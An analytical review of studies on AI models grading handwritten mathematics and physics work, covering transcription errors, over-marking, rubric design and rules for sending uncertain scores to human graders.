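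In the calculus example, the repairs stopped once the prompt told the model not to correct errors, but such an instruction cannot rule them out. Transcribing each page several times would catch some of the remaining repairs. If a model repairs a particular mistake on one run in three, three independent transcriptions will disagree two times out of three, and a person can then check the page. As with repeated grading, a mistake that the model repairs on every run would still go unnoticed.

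When newer models misread handwriting, they still tend to produce text that is more likely than what was written. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WildHandBench*, tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 500 handwritten documents such as letters, medical records and formulas, two thirds of them in simplified Chinese. For each misread passage, they checked whether a language model gave a higher probability to the transcribed text than to the text on the page. It did for 63% to 91% of the models' errors, depending on the model tested, and for 49% of the errors of people who read the same pages. People tended to leave gaps where they could not read something, while the models filled them with fluent text. The measure always counts added text as this kind of error, which raises the models' figures slightly, and few of the documents are school work. But a model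 that tends to replace what is on the page with more likely text will tend to turn a pupil's 3 + 2 = 6 into 3 + 2 = 5.

### Russian exam solutions and a specially trained model

*CHECK-MAT* (Khrulev, 2025) compared complete marks from seven models with expert marks for 122 handwritten solutions. The solutions and expert marks came from the official guide for examiners of the Russian Unified State Exam, which pupils sit at the end of school. The maximum mark was 2, 3 or 4, depending on the question. The models marked the solutions under three conditions: with the question alone, with the correct final answer, and with a full worked solution.

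OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, did best. With the correct final answer in the prompt, it matched the expert mark on 57% of solutions and was off by 0.6 marks on average. The other models matched the expert mark on 25% to 48% of solutions. A full worked solution did not help o4-mini, which then matched on 54%.

The models did worst on geometry. With the full solution, o4-mini matched the expert on 10 of the 33 geometry solutions and on 56 of the other 89. Khrulev suggests that the models struggle to connect a freehand diagram with the reasoning that depends on it. The length of the mark scale doesn't explain the difference, because o4-mini did better on four-mark questions than on the geometry questions, which are worth three.

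The models also tended to give too many marks on some of the algebra. Solutions to trigonometric equations averaged 0.95 out of 2 from experts and 1.48 from o4-mini. For logarithmic inequalities, the averages were 1.11 and 1.68. Six of the seven models over-marked both types, as expected of graders that overlook mistakes, but o4-mini was slightly too strict on the questions worth four marks. These figures may not apply to ordinary exam scripts, because there were only 15 to 21 solutions per question type and the exam authorities probably chose the examples to illustrate difficult decisions.

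All of these were general-purpose models. In *VEHME*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model specifically to mark handwritten mathematics. The model first learned to imitate written assessments by QwQ-32B, a larger model that is good at checking mathematical steps. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, earning one point for the right verdict and one for describing the error correctly, with smaller adjustments for features such as length and repetition. A separate program draws a box around each expression on the page so that the model can follow lines that slope or wander.

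VEHME beat the other open models on FERMAT and on a Korean collection of school answers, and came close to the commercial ones. This is encouraging for schools that want to run a grader on their own computers. However, QwQ-32B both wrote the training examples and judged the descriptions of errors, so VEHME has probably picked up any mistakes that QwQ-32B makes consistently. VEHME also receives a reference answer, which the nine models in the original FERMAT test did not, so its results are not comparable with theirs.

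### Newer models

Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these tests. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are all several generations old. The 11 models that Lucy and colleagues tested give some idea of how quickly the difficulty with erroneous work is shrinking. The gap fell from 9.2 points to 8.4 between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, and from 9.4 to 8.9 between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. It fell more between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, from 8.7 to 5.9.

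The closest result from late 2026 comes from a Belgian entrance exam that Schaus and Ronval graded with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average error on 1,752 scripts was between 4.7% and 7.1% of the scale. A grader that missed mistakes as often as GPT-4o did on FERMAT would be very unlikely to have such a small average error. But the applicants were older than most of the pupils in these tests, and the average error in marks does not measure how many mistakes the model overlooked.

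## Reading errors and judging errors in two American university courses

An AI grader can give a handwritten solution the wrong mark because it misread the page or because it misjudged what the student wrote. A sharper photograph can help with the first kind of error but not the second. Studies of courses at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of California, Irvine, examined individual errors in enough detail to provide some evidence of which kind is more common.

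### Photographed solutions at Illinois

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly cheap models on 600 solutions to five questions. Three questions came from a numerical methods course, where students worked in groups of three during a lecture for extra credit and photographed their work with a laptop or phone. The other two came from supervised midterm exams in a dynamics course, where students put their scratch paper under a document camera. Students in both courses could check and crop the image before submitting it.

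The numbers in each question varied from student to student. The model received the question with that student's numbers, the instructor's rubric and usually a reference answer. In one request, it transcribed the student's page and decided which rubric items applied. The instructors, who were also among the researchers, had graded every solution, and students never saw the AI's output. The table shows how often each model's decision on a rubric item matched the instructor's.

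| Question | Solutions | Rubric items | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error and residual (numerical methods) | 55 | 6 | 95% | 87% | 96% |
| Steady state of a Markov process (numerical methods) | 69 | 7 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Hessian matrix (numerical methods) | 122 | 9 | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Projection of a vector (dynamics) | 242 | 5 | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Motion of a rigid body (dynamics) | 112 | 7 | 92% | 88% | 93% |

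These error rates are per decision, and a student's mark depends on several decisions. On the projection question, Gemini got 11% of decisions wrong, with five decisions per solution. That would affect 11% of students if all five decisions were wrong in each affected solution, and 55% if only one was. The actual share is somewhere in between, since one bad photograph can cause several wrong decisions.

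All three models did worse on the exam questions. Levine and colleagues found that some document camera images were out of focus or blurred by motion, which probably explains some of the gap. But three students working together in a lecture are also likely to produce tidier and more correct work than one student in an exam, and models tend to grade correct work more accurately, as they did with the American school pupils.

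### How many of the errors were misreadings

For every disagreement with the instructor, the researchers read the model's output and classified the error. They counted missing text, invented text and misread expressions as transcription errors, and everything else as errors in applying the rubric. According to the study, 87% of Gemini's errors were transcription errors. Allowing for rounding, that matches the unweighted average of the percentages for the five questions, (92 + 100 + 100 + 71 + 75)/5 = 87.6.

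A plain average gives a question with about five errors as much weight as one with about 133. The questions can instead be weighted by their number of errors, which is the number of decisions (solutions times rubric items) multiplied by the share that Gemini got wrong.

| Question | Decisions | Wrong | Number wrong | Share due to transcription | Transcription errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error and residual | 55 × 6 = 330 | 4% | 13 | 92% | 12 |
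| Markov process | 69 × 7 = 483 | 1% | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Hessian matrix | 122 × 9 = 1,098 | 1% | 11 | 100% | 11 |
| Projection | 242 × 5 = 1,210 | 11% | 133 | 71% | 95 |
| Rigid body | 112 × 7 = 784 | 7% | 55 | 75% | 41 |
| **All five** | **3,905** | **5.6%** | **217** | **75%** | **164** |

The weighted share of errors caused by misreading is 164/217, or about 75%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the exact figure could be between 74% and 77%. Misreading is still the main cause, but about one error in four comes from judging, twice the share that the headline figure implies.

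The weighting also changes the comparison between models. Levine and colleagues report that rubric errors made up 28% of the GPT models' errors and 13% of Gemini's. After weighting, the shares are about 19% for GPT-5 mini, 26% for GPT-5.1 and 25% for Gemini. GPT-5 mini and Gemini each made about 50 rubric errors, and Gemini did better overall because it made fewer reading errors.

GPT-5.1 made about twice as many rubric errors, a third of them on the question about error and residual. The question did not specify the order of subtraction, so the rubric accepted the correct vector or its negative, but GPT-5.1 sometimes did not accept the negative. Across the study, models also marked complex rubric items as met when the student had supplied only some of the required parts, and they sometimes rejected a rounded decimal because they had miscalculated the matching fraction.

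### Blurred photographs and invented answers

Many of the transcription errors came from blurred or low-resolution images. In the numerical methods course, the blur often came from students photographing a tablet screen, and the system now accepts screenshots. On some pages, the course staff were also unsure what the student had written. Human graders could often guess the rest from the legible part, but Levine and colleagues admit that these guesses can be wrong. The reference scores are therefore probably least reliable on the same pages where the AI makes most of its mistakes.

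Rotated photographs also caused errors, even though the upload page had a tool for turning them. One student's solution to the projection question was uploaded rotated by 90 degrees. The model generated a full derivation and marked the student's circled answer as equivalent to the instructor's, but it had made up the correct answer it attributed to the student. The same paragraph of its output mentioned that the photo was rotated, so the software had enough information to send the page to a person.

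The invented text sometimes resembled the reference solution, which was in the prompt because the model transcribed and graded in one request. Levine's group chose this design because they had previously found it more accurate than transcribing and grading separately. AI graded the Swiss physics exam without a transcript.

Gemini wrongly ticked rubric items 2.5 times as often as it wrongly left them unticked, and Levine and colleagues link this to the invented answers. Almost all of the imbalance comes from the projection question, where the study's percentages work out to about 109 wrong ticks and 24 wrong omissions. The other four questions together had about 46 and 38. A wrong tick also doesn't always give a student undeserved credit, because the projection rubric included an item for a "blurry or bad photo". The 2.5 to 1 ratio is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3 Flash is lenient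 in general, though the model may still be too generous when it cannot read a page. Levine and colleagues consider it accurate enough for practice problems if students know that it makes mistakes, but not for exams that count.

### The same grader with a perfect transcript

In the Illinois study, the researchers had to infer the cause of each error from what the model wrote. A more direct test is to correct the model's reading of the work and see how much the grading improves. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with homework from an undergraduate course in circuit analysis. Experts proofread the transcripts of 513 handwritten solutions by 11 students, including descriptions of the hand-drawn circuits. GPT-5.1 then graded the solutions from the proofread transcripts and from transcripts by various models.

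Under the rubric, solutions lost points for wrong equations, faulty methods, wrong units, calculation errors and missing steps. The table shows how often the grades agreed with an expert's, first on whether the solution contained any mistake and then on the exact deductions.

| Who read the page | Transcripts with a misreading | Agreement on any mistake | Agreement on exact deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
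| Human experts | – | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.6% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 85.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| Teaching assistant, grading by hand | – | 83.6% | 81.3% |

When GPT-5.1 read the solutions itself, its deductions differed from the expert's on 38% of them. With perfect transcripts, they still differed on 25.5%, so better reading removed only a third of the disagreements. Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts worked almost as well as perfect ones, even though more than a third contained a misreading. Only 7.6% of those misreadings changed a grade, since many concerned parts of the page that the rubric did not cover.

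About 72% of the solutions were correct. If "correct" means they lost no points, a grader that gave everyone full marks would match the expert's exact deductions about 72% of the time. GPT-5.1 barely beat this baseline with perfect transcripts and fell well short of it with its own transcripts.

Misreadings in this course mostly made students lose marks they had earned, whereas in Illinois they tended to raise marks. A likely reason is that the model transcribed the work here in a separate step, without marking it, and a misread symbol usually makes correct work look wrong.

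Sun and colleagues then listed typical misreadings and had GPT-5.1 look for them in 821 new solutions. GPT-5.1 regraded most of the suspect solutions, and a teaching assistant graded those where it was unsure. With GPT-5.1 as the reader, agreement on exact deductions rose from 66.9% to 75.8%, and the teaching assistant graded only 4.4% of solutions. The check covers only solutions that lost points in the first round, so a student whose mistake the AI had missed would keep full marks.

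*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) goes further and concludes that handwriting recognition does not limit current models. Its graders made almost no errors on perfect handwritten solutions and clearly more on imperfect ones. But perfect solutions are a poor test of reading, because a model that tends to read unclear symbols as the correct ones will get them right. The results from perfect transcripts in the circuits course are better evidence that judging limits accuracy, and they imply that judging causes a larger share of the errors than the Illinois figures suggest.

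### Calculus quizzes at Irvine

The largest of these studies, *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. The researchers ran their system on quizzes in a calculus sequence for three terms in 2025 and based the main results on nearly 800 students in the spring. The quizzes counted for about a tenth of the course grade. Teaching assistants gave the official marks, and students received the AI's marks and comments for reference only.

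The answer sheets had one box for the working and another for the final answer. GPT-4.1 mini transcribed each box into typed formulas, and a separate request graded the transcript. Reviewers rated 12.4% of the transcripts as problematic and the rest as exact or good enough for grading. These figures make the system look slightly better than it was because the researchers excluded pages their software could not process, such as those where students had written outside the boxes, and one class whose scans had stray lines across them.

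GPT-4.1 mini produced acceptable transcripts for 84% of 171 solutions chosen as difficult, compared with 55% for Mathpix, the tool used for the Swiss exam in 2024. The model did better because it used the context. One student summing a geometric series left out the brackets around 2/3 before raising it to a power, and wrote a minus sign so faintly that "1 − 2/3" could be mistaken for the mixed number 1⅔. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the brackets and read the minus sign, as most teachers would. Mathpix read the page more literally, and the student lost a point.

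The same use of context lets the model correct students' real mistakes, although the researchers found this in fewer than 2% of samples after they told it not to. It also led GPT-4.1 mini to sometimes invent a whole solution when a box was blank or nearly blank. Printing the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes, along with a firmer instruction, suppressed this. Most of the remaining failures on the difficult solutions involved fractions within fractions, where the main fraction bar was hard to identify. Telling the model to ignore crossed-out work also often made it drop valid work nearby.

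The researchers compared 3,945 AI marks with the teaching assistants' marks. The AI's marks were 0.40 points lower on average. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of them were within one point of the assistant's. Published examples from the quizzes were worth three, four and six points, so agreement within one point is a lenient test, as it was for the school essays.

Averaging the quiz results gives a mean difference of −0.41 and a mean absolute error of 0.70. Together they show how much of the error went in each direction. If U is the average amount by which the AI under-marks, counting zero when it does not, and O is the same for over-marking, then

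$$O - U = -0.41, \qquad O + U = 0.70,$$

so U is about 0.55 and O about 0.15. Nearly four fifths of the total gap was the AI giving too little. The researchers attribute most of the large shortfalls to misread handwriting or lenient assistants.

When the AI gave a much higher mark than the assistant, it was not always wrong. One student, asked to find the local maximum of x/(x² + 9), got the derivative wrong, found only one of the two critical points and never gave the maximum value. The assistant gave 2 points and the AI gave 5. The assistant's rubric had a few broad levels, while the AI's had separate credit for each stage. The researchers consider both marks defensible.

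More than 20 reviewers, from graduate students to advanced high school students, then checked the AI's work on 3,851 answers. They judged 79.8% of its evaluations fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect. Besides misreading some answers, the AI penalised valid methods that the rubric did not list and was too generous to solutions that followed the familiar steps with faulty reasoning. Over 90% of its marks were within one point of the reviewer's, compared with about 80% of the assistants' marks. The AI's marks were closer partly because the reviewers used its rubric, and they could probably see its evaluation when they chose a mark.

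Two reviewers used the same rubric to mark the 171 difficult solutions, but they gave exactly the same mark on only about 45% of them. The researchers also graded each solution three times with GPT-4.1 mini and three times with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4.1 mini's marks varied much less from run to run, but when the reviewers saw a difference in accuracy, they more often preferred o3-mini.

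### Two rubrics and the higher score

To avoid penalising unusual but valid methods, the Irvine researchers graded most questions twice, with a fixed rubric and a flexible one, and kept the higher score. One three-point question asked for the sum

$$\sum_{n=3}^{\infty} \frac{2^{n-1}}{3^{n+3}} = \frac{4/729}{1 - 2/3} = \frac{4}{243}.$$

The fixed rubric gave one point for finding the ratio 2/3, one for the first term 4/729 and one for the summation and final value. The flexible rubric gave all three points for coherent reasoning that led to 4/243 or an equivalent form, and partial credit for any correct component. One student wrote the correct expression but with confusing notation around it, and did not simplify it. The answer got 2 points under the fixed rubric, losing half a point for the unclear first term and half for the thin justification. It got 3 under the flexible rubric, the same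 mark the assistant gave.

On the last two quizzes of each course, the higher of the two rubric scores was closer on average to the assistants' marks than the score from either rubric alone. The researchers think this is because taking the higher score credits valid reasoning that one rubric may miss. But it also raises marks in general, which alone would reduce the gap if the AI was too strict to begin with.

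Here m is again the chance that a grading overlooks a wrong step, and f the chance that it rejects a correct one. If two gradings of a one-mark step err independently, taking the higher score gives an undeserved mark with probability 1 − (1 − m)² and withholds a deserved one with probability f². When m and f are both 0.2, the chance of an undeserved mark rises from 20% to 36%, and the chance of losing a deserved one falls from 20% to 4%. A correct step then earns 0.96 marks on average instead of 0.8, and a wrong one 0.36 instead of 0.2. Both gain 0.16, so taking the higher score separates good work from bad no better than a single grading does.

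The researchers saw the flexible rubric give a lower mark than the fixed one when correct steps did not fit together, so some of the improvement may well come from better judgement. Adding a constant to the fixed rubric's marks would have been a useful comparison. Under either rubric, a student can still get the wrong mark if the model misreads their work.

### Messy handwriting and poor photographs

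Handwriting affects the marks human graders give. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) pooled nine experiments, eight of them from 1929 to 1979, in which teachers or trainee teachers marked compositions in good or poor handwriting. Nearly all the experiments used the same text in both versions. Poor handwriting lowered the mark by 0.39 standard deviations for college students and 1.03 for school pupils. This would move a middle-ranked college essay to about the 35th percentile and a middle-ranked school essay to about the 15th.

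The most recent of the nine is *The effect of variations in handwriting and print* (Klein and Taub, 2005), in which 53 teachers marked compositions that impartial experts had graded at 80%. The teachers marked the illegible compositions about 1.1 standard deviations lower than the legible ones, although in this study the two sets were different texts of similar quality. Schaus and Ronval cite this study and a 1980 study by Briggs as evidence of handwriting bias.

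None of the markers in the nine experiments were trained in how to score the work. Exam markers may be less biased by handwriting. The British education magazine Tes reports that Meadows and Billington's 2005 review found handwriting bias in many studies, but not in some more recent studies of formal exam marking. But appearance can influence even experienced examiners. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias* quotes a GCSE English examiner from a 2018 study by Ofqual, the exam regulator in England. The examiner described estimating a mark without reading a word, from the length of the answer, the paragraphs and the readable handwriting.

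Typing out handwritten work also biases human marking. In seven experiments that Graham and colleagues pooled, typed copies of handwritten texts scored 0.48 standard deviations lower than the originals. Russell and Tao (2004) found the same effect and suggested that errors are easier to see in type, markers expect more of printed text, and handwriting gives them a stronger sense of the writer. Extra training for the markers removed the effect.

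For AI graders, no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done what the older studies did with teachers, which is to present the same open-ended solution in neat and messy handwriting, or in a sharp and a blurred photograph, and compare the marks. Levine and colleagues saw more errors on poor images, but the students who submitted them may also have differed in other ways. The following experiments come closest:

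- Karimi, in *A Comparative Analysis of Human and AI-Based Assessments of Second Language Essays*, a doctoral dissertation, had ten people and GPT-4 mark 75 English exam essays in their original handwriting and in typed form. The average score did not differ significantly between the formats, but seven of the ten people favoured one format or the other. GPT-4 was more consistent overall, though its marks on some criteria still varied with the format.
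- Lucy and colleagues' neat redrawings of school pupils' answers held the content fixed, but the models answered questions about the page and did not mark it.
- *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested models on 170 diagrams before and after blurring or compressing the images. Strong blur made almost no difference to three of the four sets of results and cut the fourth from 139 correct answers to 125. Compression cut one score from 167 to 153, but even heavier compression cut it only to 160. These were not pages of student handwriting, and the models did not grade them.
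- *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* varied the style of typed answers. Outside essays, only one change made a significant difference: Qwen gave mathematics answers lower scores when the phrasing was typical of non-native speakers.

An AI grader's bias would probably differ from a teacher's. When a page is unclear, the grader can mark one student's correct work as wrong and miss another student's mistake, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. A grader that works from the image might also penalise untidiness directly, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does. A grader that works from a typed transcript cannot see how the page looks, but the Irvine researchers found that GPT-4.1 mini still took off points for disorganised or unusual presentation of correct mathematics, and they had to add an instruction against it.

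Reading errors may also affect some students more than others. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) studied exams in which students write a single letter for each answer. A specialised letter detector failed on cursive and European letter forms because its training data did not include them, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read many of them correctly. A student who learned to write in another country could therefore lose marks with one system and not with another. General models handle more styles, but a course with many international students would still need to check error rates by handwriting style. None of the studies of open-ended work has done so.

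The missing experiment would not be difficult, because Nath and colleagues already had 43 people copy out mathematics solutions with known errors and photograph them. Researchers could have a neat writer and a messy writer copy each solution, take one clear and one poor photo of each copy, and compare the AI's marks across the four photos. They would need to report results for correct and faulty solutions separately.

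## One Swiss thermodynamics exam graded by three generations of AI

Nearly every study so far tested models from one period on its own set of scripts, so a newer study may get better results because its handwriting is tidier or its questions are easier. A thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, allows a fairer comparison because Kortemeyer, who works there, has had three generations of AI systems grade the same handwritten answers. Engineering students sat the exam on 30 January 2024, and the latest results date from the end of November 2026.

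The two-hour exam had four problems in 18 parts, worth 69.5 points in total. The problems covered a cooled reactor, an aircraft engine, a hot gas that melts ice and a freeze-drying process. Students needed only 26 points to pass, and many skipped whole parts. Of the 434 students, 252 agreed to let the researchers use their work, which came to 3,041 pages. They wrote in permanent pen on paper they brought themselves, some of it with company letterheads, and scribbled out whatever they did not want marked. Two teaching assistants graded each problem, and the points they recorded serve as the reference scores.

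### The three systems

In *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) used Mathpix to transcribe the handwriting and OpenAI's GPT-4V for diagrams and anything Mathpix could not read. They then had a text-only version of GPT-4 score the transcript ten times and averaged the scores.

A lot of the students' work was lost in transcription. Mathpix often missed diagrams that were close to the margin or level with a formula. It treated many crossed-out calculations as pictures, and GPT-4V sometimes transcribed them as if they hadn't been crossed out. One part of the exam asked for a temperature–entropy diagram, a standard sketch of how the air in an engine heats up, expands and cools. GPT-4V described one student's attempt as a curve with three marked points, a horizontal axis that might stand for distance and a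 vertical axis that could represent intensity. Its description of the diagram in the official solution was better but also contained physics errors, so the scorer had to compare two faulty descriptions.

GPT-4 also made mistakes in tracking and adding points. When it received all 22 rubric items for the first problem in one request, it often left some out or awarded more points than an item was worth. When the researchers asked for a single mark for the whole problem, it graded the five parts anyway, and in one run it added 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 to get 11.5 instead of 11. The researchers settled on asking for one mark per part for the full set of exams.

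In *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, published in a journal in 2025, GPT-4o transcribed each page and described the diagrams in German. GPT-4 Turbo then graded one part at a time and reported, as a percentage, how fully the student had met each rubric item. If the average over ten runs was 60% on a two-point item, the student got 1.2 points. The prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to work out whether a wrong digit was the student's mistake or a transcription error, which is hard to judge without seeing the page, and not to deduct points for the latter. Earlier tests had shown that software tends to read a German handwritten 1 as a 7 and a 4 as a 9, so the revised rubric for the engine diagram included a warning that point 1 might appear as point 7.

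This system cost about $7 per exam, roughly what the researchers would pay a teaching assistant for 20 minutes of grading at $20 an hour. If the assistant still has to grade half of each exam, the AI saves about $3.30 in wages, which is less than it costs. The researchers thought three runs might have been enough for answers that were clearly right or wrong, which would have made the system cheaper.

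In 2026, GPT-6 Astra received each student's complete exam and the full reference file as PDFs in a single request. It judged whether the student met each of 95 all-or-nothing criteria. GPT-6 Astra had written these criteria in advance, along with accepted alternatives and rules for crediting later steps that were consistent with an earlier mistake. It graded each exam only once, and ordinary code checked that no criterion was missing and added up the points.

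### A derivation, a diagram and a calculation

Kortemeyer chose three parts of the exam to represent different kinds of work. They are a derivation of the cooling water's average temperature (2.5 points), the engine diagram (8 points), and a calculation of the pressure and mass of the gas under a piston (5.5 points). The table compares the AI's scores with the teaching assistants' on the same exams, 251 for the calculation and 252 for each of the other two parts. It includes all of the AI's scores, with none set aside for human review.

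| Part | Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | R² | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| | Slope | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Diagram | R² | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| | Slope | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Calculation | R² | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| | Slope | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

AI grading improved most on the diagram. On the line fitted to the 2024 grades, a diagram that earned nothing from the assistants would get 1.7 points from the AI and a perfect one would get 2.2, so the 2024 system was in effect giving everyone about the same mark. In 2026, the same two diagrams would get 0.5 and 7.6.

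There was little progress between 2024 and 2025, although GPT-4o read handwriting better than the older tools. It recognised the sketch with the "intensity" axis as a temperature–entropy diagram and listed the steps of the cycle. But the mark depends on details that a prose description can easily lose, such as whether a line is vertical, which means that entropy stays constant, or leans to the right.

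The calculation has the weakest of the three results in 2026. The slope of the line hardly changed from 2025, but the intercept rose. A student who got no points from the assistants would get about 1.1 of the 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra, and a student with full marks would get 5.4. This pattern fits a grader that overlooks some mistakes and rarely marks correct work as wrong, although the assistants may also have been strict with incomplete working.

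### Totals for the whole exam

The last column shows what each fitted line would give a student who had 50 points from the teaching assistants.

| System | R² | Slope | Offset, in points | AI total for a student with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.46 | 0.70 | −0.42 | 35 |
| 2025, first rubric | 0.48 | 0.54 | −0.05 | 27 |
| 2025, final rubric | 0.43 | 0.48 | +1.44 | 25 |
| 2026 | 0.94 | 0.997 | +1.85 | 52 |

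The 2025 system's R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.48 across three versions of the rubric, so it was no better than the 2024 system on the totals, and it compressed the marks more. One likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo could give any percentage of an item's points, while the assistants nearly always gave all or none. If a model gives 100% on half of its runs and 0% on the others, the student ends up with half the points, which the assistants hardly ever gave. In 2026, each criterion was all or nothing, as it was for the assistants.

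With a slope of 0.997, GPT-6 Astra did not compress the totals. It gave about 1.85 points more than the assistants at every level, or 2.7% of the maximum. A constant difference is easy to correct once measured, but left uncorrected, it would matter to students near the pass mark. On the fitted line, a student with a little over 24 points from the assistants would get 26 from the AI and pass.

The remaining scatter is harder to correct. When R² is 0.94, the AI's totals typically fall about a quarter of their standard deviation from the fitted line. Kortemeyer does not give the standard deviation, but if it were 12 points, the typical error would be about 3 points even after correcting for the AI's generosity. With an R² of 0.46, it would be about 9 points.

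For the 2024 system, Kortemeyer and colleagues also compared who passed. They set the AI's pass mark at 24 points, close to half the highest total the AI gave. Their published percentages correspond to these counts.

| | Passed by the assistants | Failed by the assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the AI | 89 | 5 |
| Failed by the AI | 90 | 68 |

The AI would have failed half of the students who passed. Part of the reason is the pass mark of 24 points, because a 24 from this AI corresponds on the fitted line to about 35 from the assistants. A lower pass mark for the AI's grades would have let many of these students pass, but also more of the students who had failed. The researchers concluded that a person has to check any exam the AI fails.

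### What else changed between the systems

Between 2025 and 2026, the researchers replaced the model, dropped the transcription, rewrote the rubric, changed how the AI gives partial credit and gave it the whole exam at once. They made these changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much each one contributed. Kortemeyer acknowledges this and describes the comparison as one between complete systems.

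Two of the four 2025 rubric items for the derivation contained the copying errors that the statistical checks had missed, which may partly explain the low R² of 0.36 on that part. The 2026 instructions included guidance on handling inconsistencies in the reference material. Repeated grading probably favoured the older systems, though, because their scores were averages over ten runs, while GPT-6 Astra graded each exam once.

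Kortemeyer could not rerun the old systems because OpenAI has retired some of the models. Having GPT-6 Astra grade the 2025 transcripts with the 2025 rubric would still be informative, if the transcripts survive. The study of circuit-analysis homework separated reading the work from judging it in a similar way.

GPT-6 Astra's training data may also have included the exam. Students took it in 2024, and the earlier papers published the rubric items, including the numerical answers. Knowing these answers would not reveal what a particular student wrote, and the reference file contained them anyway, but only a new exam could rule out any effect.

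The human scores have limits too. The 2026 study used the points on the original grading sheets rather than regrading the exams, and it counted blank cells as zero. If an assistant forgot to fill in a cell, the recorded score left out any points the student had earned there, and an AI that awarded them would look too generous. For seven exams, the total from the sheets also differs from the one in the summary in the same file. Kortemeyer gives no figure for how closely the two assistants on each problem agreed, so it is unclear whether an R² of 0.94 is close to what two careful people would reach on this exam.

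### Sending uncertain work to a person

Each of the three systems came with a rule for deciding which scores to accept and which to pass on to a teaching assistant.

#### Spread over repeated runs

The 2024 rule used the spread of the ten scores, much as the SURE method does for short answers. The researchers accepted an exam if the standard deviations of all its part scores added up to less than 10 points and its total was above 1. This kept 212 of the 252 exams, or 84%, but R² rose only from 0.46 to 0.49.

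It helped even less with pass decisions. From the published percentages, the AI would have failed 139 of the 212 accepted exams, and 79 of those 139 students had passed. Bad transcripts are one cause, since all ten runs scored the same text. The one-point minimum removes only exams whose transcripts failed almost entirely.

A total can also be correct when the marks for individual steps are wrong. In a test with the detailed rubric, GPT-4's marks for one student on the first problem ranged from 5.5 to 14.5 out of 15 and averaged 11.5, the same as the assistants' mark. But that average included 0.92 points for an energy balance and 0.66 for an entropy balance, both of which the assistants had marked as zero. These extra points were offset by fractions of points that GPT-4 withheld on steps the assistants had accepted.

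#### Misfit with an item-response model

The 2025 rule asked whether each judgement was surprising for that student. It used item response theory, here in the form of the Rasch model with one extra quantity, the discrimination, which describes how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. For a student with ability θ and a rubric item with difficulty β and discrimination α, the expected fulfilment is

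$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

The misfit is the distance between p and the AI's average judgement q:

$$u = |p - q|.$$

For a strong student with ability 2 and an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the expected fulfilment is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If the AI judges that the student met only 0.10 of the item, the misfit is 0.78. That exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the system sends the item to an assistant, who may find a misread symbol or a mistake by the student.

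If a weak student, with an ability of −2, receives the same judgement of 0.10, the expected fulfilment is 0.12, so the misfit is only 0.02 and the system accepts the score. Nobody would check it, even if the student had solved the step and the AI had misread it. The rule protects students with good marks elsewhere from unexpected zeros, but it does not protect weaker students.

The problem is worse because the student ability estimates come from the AI's own scores. If the AI misreads a student's handwriting throughout, the student will look weak and the low scores will look normal. Some bad handwriting does show up as misfit, because the AI reads parts of it correctly. The researchers found that high misfit clustered in particular students more than in particular rubric items.

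To guard against wrong zeros, the researchers added a stricter rule under which the AI could only award credit and a person had to check every item it marked as wrong. The results for the totals of the accepted items were:

| Rule | Share of judgements accepted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit below 0.5 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Misfit below 0.5, and the AI gave credit | 50% | 0.91 |
| Full credit from the AI and misfit below 0.9 | 21% | 0.96 |

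An R² of 0.91 partly reflects how much work each student had in the comparison, so its apparent closeness to the 2026 result may be misleading. Suppose three students have 20, 40 and 60 accepted items worth one point each. Under the stricter rule, the AI gives them 20, 40 and 60 points. If the assistants credited only half of the items, they gave 10, 20 and 30 points, and R² is exactly 1 even though half of the AI's awards were wrong. Kortemeyer uses a similar example to warn against reading these figures as accuracy.

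The actual errors were much smaller than that. With half of the judgements accepted, the fitted line shows 24.2 points from the AI for a student who got 20 from the assistants. Since the AI gave full credit for every accepted item, roughly one in six of its points was credit that the assistants had refused. That share is a far better guide to the risk than the R² of 0.91.

The percentages in the table also leave out any part on which the AI gave zero for everything, because the researchers assumed the student had skipped it. Kortemeyer reports that the assistants had given some credit for 43% of those parts. A system that treated all of them as skipped would have denied marks to the students who had earned that credit, without anyone checking.

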